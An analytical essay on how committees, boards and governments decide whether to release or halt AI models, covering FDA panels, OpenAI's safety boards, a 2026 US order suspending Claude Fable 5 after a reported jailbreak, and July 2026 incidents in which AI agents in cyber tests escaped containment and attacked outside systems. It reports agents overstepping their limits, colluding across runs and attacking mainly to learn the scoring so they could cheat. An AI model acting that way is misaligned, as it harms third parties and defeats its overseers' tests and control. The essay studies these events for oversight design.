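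A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record how confident members are. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) covers 990 explanations of votes on cancer drugs. Members described the choice as difficult in only 9.3% of them, but one said it had been "51-49 in my head", and that vote counted as much as a confident one. Another member thought a drug should be approved but struggled with a question about whether its benefits outweighed its risks. A yes-or-no choice therefore seems adequate for most votes, provided the FDA chooses the question carefully and reads the explanations.

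### When every member must agree

FDA panels don't need to be unanimous. For a dangerous AI system, requiring every member's consent can be safer if members vote according to their own evidence, because one person who notices the danger can then stop the release. In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that rational members often won't vote this way, even if they all want the same outcome. Like the juror in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, they consider only the case in which their own vote would change the result.

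In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer applied this idea to juries that must be unanimous to convict. They showed that the rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

The same argument applies to a release that needs everyone's approval. Suppose a committee has six members, each with private evidence that is right 70% of the time. Safe and dangerous systems are equally common, and both errors are equally bad. A member who has seen signs of danger knows that her vote matters only if the other five approve. If they vote according to their evidence, their approval means there are five favourable pieces of evidence against her one unfavourable piece. The odds that the system is safe are then about 30 to one, so she votes to approve it.

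But if everyone did this, the others' approval would tell her nothing. As with the developers who could each publish a model, the reasoning is consistent only if members who have seen signs of danger approve some of the time, with a probability *r*. With *n* members of competence *p*, this probability satisfies

$$\left(\frac{p+(1-p)r}{1-p+pr}\right)^{n-1}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is how strongly everyone else's approval points to safety, and the right side is how strongly the member's own evidence points to danger. When the two are equal, she has no reason to prefer either vote. For six members with competence 0.7, *r* is about 65%.

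| Members | Rule and voting behaviour | A dangerous system gets out | A safe system stays back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All must approve, members follow their own evidence | 0.07% | 88% |
| 6 | All must approve, members vote strategically | 19% | 48% |
| 6 | Four must approve | 7% | 26% |
| 11 | All must approve, members vote strategically | 21% | 48% |
| 11 | Six must approve | 8% | 8% |

When members vote strategically, a six-member board that requires unanimous approval releases more than twice as many dangerous systems as one that requires four votes, and it also holds back more safe ones. Under unanimity, the chance of a mistaken release is 14% with three members and rises towards 23% as the panel grows. Under the two majority rules in the table, members have no reason to vote against their own evidence.

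The result depends on how cautious the members are. If all six wanted to be 90% sure before releasing a system, requiring unanimity would let through 0.4% of dangerous systems, compared with 1.1% if five approvals were enough. But it would also hold back 83% of safe systems instead of 58%. So unanimity can reduce mistaken releases, but whether it does depends on how the members respond to it.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three and six. Each participant received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, the theory predicts that people whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. Participants voted against their clue in this way roughly a third of the time in the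 smaller groups and nearly half the time in the larger ones.

The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well, because groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Small departures from the predicted strategy can make a large difference when everyone has to agree. If members of a group of six voted to convict despite a clue pointing to innocence 48% of the time instead of 65%, the chance that all six would convict an innocent defendant would fall from 19% to about 7%. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes.

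A release panel could avoid much of the problem if its members talked before voting. Members who want the same outcome have no reason to hide their evidence, and once they have shared it, nobody needs to guess what the others saw. This is harder if members have different interests, as two companies usually do.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models for major risks before release. The board has no public record of its votes comparable to the FDA's transcripts, so its accuracy is unknown. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from disputes over whether it had reviewed a model.

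In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman initially denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that the test had included an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand.

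Another dispute concerned what OpenAI's directors were told. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence and found that the joint board had approved only one. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times.

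OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the directors did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over concerns about product safety. That finding is about the directors' motives and does not establish whether the information they received about approvals was accurate.

Under a jury theorem, skipping a review is worse than doing it poorly, because the committee's judgment has no effect on the decision. Suppose a committee would wrongly approve 8% of dangerous systems, and a company deciding alone would approve 30%. If one dangerous system in five bypasses the committee, the share approved rises from 8% to about 12%. It would rise further if staff were most likely to skip the review when they expected objections.

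### A board's information and power

OpenAI's directors had more formal power than any advisory panel. On 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

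This shows two limits on board oversight, though it is little evidence of whether the directors were right. First, the directors depended on the chief executive for much of their information. Toner has said that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Second, they had the legal authority to dismiss him but couldn't make the decision last, because employees and an investor could threaten the company's survival. A board that expects a reversal like this may hesitate to stop a release, even one that most of its members think is dangerous.

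OpenAI has since given a smaller group explicit power over releases. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, without Altman as a member, and put Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, in charge. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used this power.

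When committee members are evenly divided, a release goes ahead if a majority is needed to halt it, but not if a majority is needed to approve it. OpenAI's committee had four members in late 2025. If each were right 70% of the time, independently, and halting a release took three votes, the committee would release a dangerous system 35% of the time and hold back a safe one 8% of the time. If release took three votes instead, those figures would be reversed. A single member would make each error 30% of the time. Requiring a majority to halt may therefore stop fewer dangerous systems than leaving the decision to one person, but it also holds back far fewer safe ones. It would be useful to know how OpenAI's committee resolves a tie.

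### What the September 2026 accord adds

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an agreement with President Trump that extends board oversight. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should set up controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check that those controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports and ensure problems are fixed. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner on the Deployment Safety Board, is not among the six.

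Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

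The accord could help directors with the problem Toner described, because an auditor who reports to them gives them a source of information other than the chief executive. How much this helps depends on whether auditors run their own tests or only read the company's. The companies also hire the auditors, who may worry about losing the work if they are too critical.

None of these arrangements is a vote on whether to release a particular model. An auditor could find that every control works as intended while the company releases a model that those controls were not designed to catch. A board committee that reviews compliance may learn of a dangerous release only afterwards, unless the company must also submit the decision to it beforehand.

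## The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: one authority decides

FDA panels only advise, and OpenAI's boards belong to the company whose models they review. In contrast, the US Commerce Department stopped two AI models from outside the company that made them. On 12 June 2026, it sent a single letter restricting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had launched three days earlier. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended.

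### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with stronger safeguards on Fable, as with the later 5.2 versions. Anthropic launched both on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was open to anyone, while Mythos went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems designed to detect requests for potentially harmful hacking help and block the answer. Getting past such safeguards is called jailbreaking.

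The department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited export-control laws, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States.

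Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. It might have avoided the order by withdrawing Fable voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to do this and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

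On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", presumably the risk of the model reaching the wrong people. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the department trusted the named users more than Fable's protections.

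The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to report malicious use to the government, find and fix security problems without waiting for others to report them, and help write standards for later models.

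### What the department knew

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. CyberScoop also attributes the administration's alarm to Amazon's report.

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed that it mattered. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

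A narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are unsound, because testers can probably find one in almost any model. Suppose they find one in 90% of models with sound safeguards and 99% of models with unsound ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the safeguards are unsound by only 1.1, which raises a 10% probability to about 11%. Anthropic made the same point less formally, arguing that recalling every model with such a flaw would essentially halt new launches across the industry.

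Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which was losing money every day Fable was off. In its first statement, Anthropic described the findings as minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June. Anthropic also writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the order is hard to justify. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the department may have had intelligence it could not share.

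### Did the order correct an error or make one?

The case for the order starts with the abilities that Fable's safeguards blocked. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Amazon's technique had been the first step towards a broader jailbreak, anyone with an account might have gained those abilities. A central authority could respond within days, and a committee of rival companies could not have forced Anthropic to act.

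The order also produced some improvements. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards. However, the company had already worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to much of this anyway. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. After Fable returned, some users complained that it restricted coding and refused basic biology questions. A classifier releases or holds each answer, and this one seems to have reduced mistaken releases partly by increasing mistaken holds.

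The case against the order is that one official shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people based on one report, without giving reasons that others could check. Even if several agencies read the report, they relied on the same evidence. The people who lost access included defenders who used the models to find and fix vulnerabilities. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the order also used export-control law in an unprecedented way.

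Outsiders could object only after the order was issued. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also had to ask who in the administration could decide to restore access. Another question was whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before the government controls a new technology. That process would have made the decision somewhat more collective.

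More criticism followed in late June, after the government also intervened in an OpenAI launch. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who warned against departing from a strategy of encouraging innovation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, predicted that the restrictions would crash the American AI market. Investors and executives complained mostly about unpredictability. The critics had commercial or political reasons to object, and few knew what the department knew. But somebody should have put their questions, especially the members' question about other models, to the department before it sent the letter.

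An independent team could test who was right by applying the reported technique to harder tasks and comparing the jailbroken Fable with weaker models that anyone can use and with Mythos 5, which has lighter safeguards. If Fable did no better than the weaker models, the order was a mistaken hold. If it came close to Mythos 5, Anthropic's launch was a mistaken release and the department corrected it. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could have searched for malicious use of the technique between 9 and 12 June. Finding some would support the order, though finding none in three days would prove little.

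The department's technical evaluations would show whether the order was reasonable given what officials knew on 12 June, but a reasonable order can still turn out to be wrong. An order can also be right at first and wrong later. A suspension of a few days while officials checked Anthropic's comparison with other models would be much easier to defend than one of 18 days.

Two later events are poor evidence of whether the danger was real. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic added the new classifier, but it would have done so whether the classifier had fixed a real danger or officials wanted to withdraw a mistaken order without embarrassment. In July, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during British cybersecurity tests, but the June order was about misuse by people, not the model's own conduct.

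On the public evidence, the order looks more likely to have been a mistaken hold than a justified one, mainly because so many weaker models could do what alarmed the government. But this judgment rests largely on tests by the company that the order hurt, and it could easily change if the department published its own tests.

### GPT-5.6: a request before launch

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump had signed an executive order that favored a gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough in cybersecurity to qualify, after consulting other officials.

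The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because the order leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, and Lutnick used one of those powers against Fable. The order also gives companies no new rights they could enforce in court.

The framework did not exist yet when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's Sam Altman and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like"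 capability.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company shared the names of prospective customers and the government gave feedback on them. Based on its own tests, OpenAI had not put the strongest version, Sol, in its most dangerous category for cybersecurity. In trials on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

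CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model generally in July, at least 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide on their own releases. But in a post about Fable, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

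| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The Commerce Secretary signed the order; other agencies' roles are unclear | Two White House offices, the Commerce Secretary and CAISI |
| Published reasons | National security and fear of jailbreaks, with no technical findings | Security concerns, mostly through unnamed sources |
| Delay | 18 days under the order, with Fable unavailable to everyone | At least 13 days, with selected customers using the model |
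| Route of appeal | No published procedure; Anthropic negotiated | None, because formally there was no order |

The government handled GPT-5.6 better in most respects. More officials took part, CAISI tested the model before the general launch, and no customer lost a tool they relied on. Officials could also learn from the preview, because selected customers were using the model while the tests continued.

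But a request is even harder to challenge than an order. Congress could ask about the legal basis of the Fable directive because a directive existed. OpenAI had agreed to the request and the White House denied having decided anything, so nobody could appeal and no official had to put a finding in writing. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable's suspension, which suggests that fear wasn't its only reason for cooperating. Still, it received the request within two weeks of seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and refusing would have been risky.

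### What reasons and appeals can correct

An appeal lets a second decision-maker overturn a central authority's decision, while the authority still decides first. Suppose the Commerce Department judges 80% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones correctly. Suppose also that a court reviews every order to block a model and is right 80% of the time, independently of the department.

| Rule | A dangerous model gets out | A safe model stays back |
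|---|---|---|
| Commerce decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| A block stands only if a court agrees | 36% | 4% |
| The same, but the court is right 95% of the time | 24% | 1% |
| The same, but the court is always right | 20% | 0% |

If the court is only as accurate as the department, an appeal makes mistaken holds much rarer but mistaken releases more common. When dangerous and safe models are equally frequent, the average error rate stays at 20%. This reverses approval in sequence, since two bodies must now agree before a model is blocked. An appeal makes decisions more accurate overall only if the court knows more than the department or has better judgment.

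A court could know more than the department because it would also hear the developer's side, which for Fable would have included the tests on other models. Hearing that evidence would make no difference if the court simply deferred to the department.

Even a perfect court would leave 20% of dangerous models in circulation, because only developers appeal, and only when the government blocks their models. To correct mistaken releases, someone outside the company and the department would need a way to make the government reconsider a model it had let through.

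Published reasons make both kinds of correction easier. If Lutnick had named the ability that worried him, other companies could have checked within days whether their own models had it, and Anthropic would have known what to fix. Published reasons also leave a record that people can later use to work out how often the department is right. Publishing details of a jailbreak would help attackers, but officials can describe the type of harm and how the model compares with others without giving instructions. They can show the rest to a few people with security clearance. The four House members had offered to hold a classified meeting.

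A common severity scale for jailbreaks would also help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first measure. The companies have an interest in low scores, though, so the government would need to do some of the scoring itself.

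### The proposals before Congress

Three proposals from members of Congress and a draft bill by Anthropic would write the power to block a model into law. They differ mainly in what the government would have to show.

The FRONTIER Act, at least in the July version described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), is the most detailed about emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, which would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

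Every order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The July version also partly addresses the problem that nobody appeals against a release. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside evaluator, who would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary within 72 hours.

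The public evidence against Fable 5 would probably not have met this standard. For cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, the Act counts only assistance "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic's tests suggest that many models could provide the same help as Fable. The hearing and the stated conditions would have mattered more than the 45-day limit, which would not have shortened the suspension because a provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. The Act might also not have prevented the June order at all. It would be the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still use export controls and cite some other danger.

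Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the new version less prescriptive than its two rivals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a model whose risks are uncertain would be held back until it was approved. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a model would stay available until the Secretary could justify blocking it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would at least make refusals visible, which they weren't for GPT-5.6.

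The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This proposal would do the most to improve the evidence, because officials would not have to wait for a report from a company like Amazon. Its sponsors promise due process along with emergency powers against a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government could block models without most of the new testing that would help it decide well.

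Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking a model hardest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make a detailed case for it. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

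Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government, which seems fair after June. The draft corresponds to the rule in the table above that a block stands only if a court agrees, except that the model would stay available while the court deliberated. It therefore protects well against another order like the one against Fable, but poorly against a release that is in fact dangerous.

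None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three congressional proposals with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, but the company has promised to revise that part.

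*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

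## AI agents that broke out of tests in July 2026: deciding under time pressure

The Commerce Department could take 18 days to decide about Fable 5 because the model was switched off in the meantime. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked other organisations' computers during tests. While such an attack is under way, taking longer to make a better decision gives the agents more time to continue it.

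### How long it took to notice, stop and disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic were both measuring how well their models could break into computer systems, with many of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay inside closed test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents got around the controls and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. At Anthropic, a configuration mistake had left a partner's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, although the models had been told they were offline. The UK AISI incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 followed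 a few days later.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known unauthorised activity | May, during training; 8 July, in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack | January | 25 July |
| Detection | 19 July | 23–24 July; a fourth incident in August | 28 July |
| Containment | Began stopping test runs on 19 July | Stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July | Ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
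| First disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |

All three organisations began stopping tests within a day of someone recognising the problem, and most of the delay came before that. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage that began on 4 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the faults and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already fixed the breach early that week, according to ORX's *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*, so it stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

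Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could initially reach had noticed nothing. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office says that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The fourth incident strengthens that criticism because it took place in January and came to light in August. Both companies would have saved weeks by detecting the incidents sooner, compared with hours by deciding faster.

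OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. It also delayed a model called Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and most of it had resumed by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

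### Quick verdicts and slow ones

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours.

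The reviewers needed much longer. They had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but returned twice in August to clear up questions about the data and see a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on the last visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. OpenAI set the review's scope, which excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but little help in judging whether OpenAI reacted well.

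Anthropic later corrected its first explanation. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had kept stating that they were in a simulation. It then reran the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and concluded that they had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic regretted making such strong claims so early, explaining that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That hurry also made its search less thorough, so it missed the fourth incident. METR has since agreed to investigate all four over eight weeks, or longer if both agree.

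To stop its tests on 23 July, Anthropic needed only a reasonable suspicion that something was wrong. Deciding whether to restart takes a better understanding of the cause, because a company that misunderstands it may fix the wrong thing.

### When to stop gathering evidence

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to inspect military supplies without deciding in advance how many items to test. In his sequential test, the inspector looks at the evidence after each item and stops as soon as it favours one answer strongly enough.

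For an alarm about an AI agent, let Λ be how many times more probable the evidence so far would be if the threat were real than if it were not. Let *α* be the acceptable chance of stopping a harmless system, and *β* the acceptable chance of dismissing a real threat. Wald's rule is to keep observing as long as

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} < \Lambda < \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Above the upper limit, the inspector stops the system. Below the lower one, the inspector dismisses the alarm.

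Suppose each new signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and so multiplies or divides Λ by 7/3. An inspector who waits until one side leads by three signals is right 93% of the time, after an average of 6.4 signals. A panel of fixed size needs eleven votes to be right 92% of the time. The inspector needs fewer signals on average because clear cases can end after three.

The two limits can also differ. Someone who accepts a 20% chance of stopping a harmless system, but only a 2% chance of missing a real threat, should stop the system once danger signals outnumber safety signals by two, and dismiss the alarm only once safety signals are ahead by five.

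The basic form of Wald's test assumes that waiting for each observation does the same amount of harm. If damage is accelerating, each day of waiting does more harm than the last, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence as time passes.

Committee members may also disagree about when to stop deliberating. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri, Suen and Yariv, 2018) models a committee that receives new evidence in each period. Members can vote for either option or for more deliberation, and the committee decides when enough of them back the same option. Stricter voting rules, more patient members and more varied preferences all lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. A few impatient members can have a disproportionate influence on the outcome, especially under simple majority rule rather than a supermajority rule.

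That counts in favour of a supermajority for most decisions, but it may not in an emergency, because members who want more evidence can keep everyone waiting while the damage grows. In the model, every member of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair control the length of deliberation than require unanimity, a result that fits emergencies fairly well.

### One officer, five judges or eleven

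This example uses invented numbers. An alarm about an AI agent is real half the time. If it is real, the agent does 2^*t* − 1 units of damage before a stop on day *t*. That is 0 for an immediate stop, 7 after three days and 63 after six. Missing a real threat counts as a loss of 100, and permanently stopping a harmless system counts as a loss of 5. The judges are independent, and each is right 70% of the time.

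If the judges take *t* days and their majority is wrong with probability *e*, the expected loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[100e + (1-e)(2^t-1)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}(5e)$$

The first half covers real threats, which the judges either miss or stop after *t* days. The second covers false alarms. In the last row of the table, the system stops immediately and stays off during the review, and an unnecessary temporary stop counts as a loss of 1.

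| Procedure | Final decision right | Damage before a correct stop | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer decides at once | 70% | 0 | 15.8 |
| Five judges take three days | 84% | 7 | 11.5 |
| Eleven judges take six days | 92% | 63 | 33.1 |
| Stop at once, then eleven judges review | 92% | 0 | 4.6 |

Five judges beat the officer because their greater accuracy outweighs three days of damage. Eleven judges are more accurate than five, but they do worse than the officer. Their miss rate for real threats is 8.5 percentage points lower than that of five judges, which saves at most 8.5 units per threat, but the three extra days add 56 units of damage to every threat they catch.

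The same eleven judges do best when the system is off while they deliberate. Their advantage over five judges disappears if the loss from an unnecessary temporary stop exceeds about 15. A temporary stop would seldom cause three times as much loss as a permanent one, so stopping first is a fairly safe choice on these numbers.

### What drives the result

Because mistaken holds cause little loss in this example, stopping every system for good at the first alarm, without any review by judges, would have an expected loss of only 2.5. Review by simple majority has a higher expected loss because it wrongly restarts 8% of the real threats, each causing a loss of 100. If eight of the eleven judges have to agree before a restart, the expected loss falls to 1.8, though 43% of the harmless systems then stay off. Review by simple majority beats a permanent stop only when a mistaken permanent stop causes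 a loss of more than about 9.6. So after an emergency stop, it may be sensible to require more than a bare majority for a restart.

The case against the slow panel assumes that damage doubles every day. If damage instead rose by one unit a day, eleven judges taking six days would have an expected loss of 6.9, against 9.8 for the five judges and 15.8 for the officer. The Hugging Face attack did not follow either pattern for long. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and hundreds more joined over the next days, partly because OpenAI was launching new ones. But activity fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the runs had ended.

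The reviewers' independence also matters. If all eleven relied on one body of evidence, as in the example about Claude Mythos 5.2, they would be right 87% of the time, and the expected loss with an immediate stop would rise from 4.6 to 7.2.

Another assumption in the example is that a stop ends the damage, which may be false if the agent has stolen passwords that still work. The example also relies on a pause doing little harm. Pausing a test delays some researchers, but the order against Fable 5, which was also a stop before a review, took a working product away from its users.

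### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted a procedure close to the last row of the table. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

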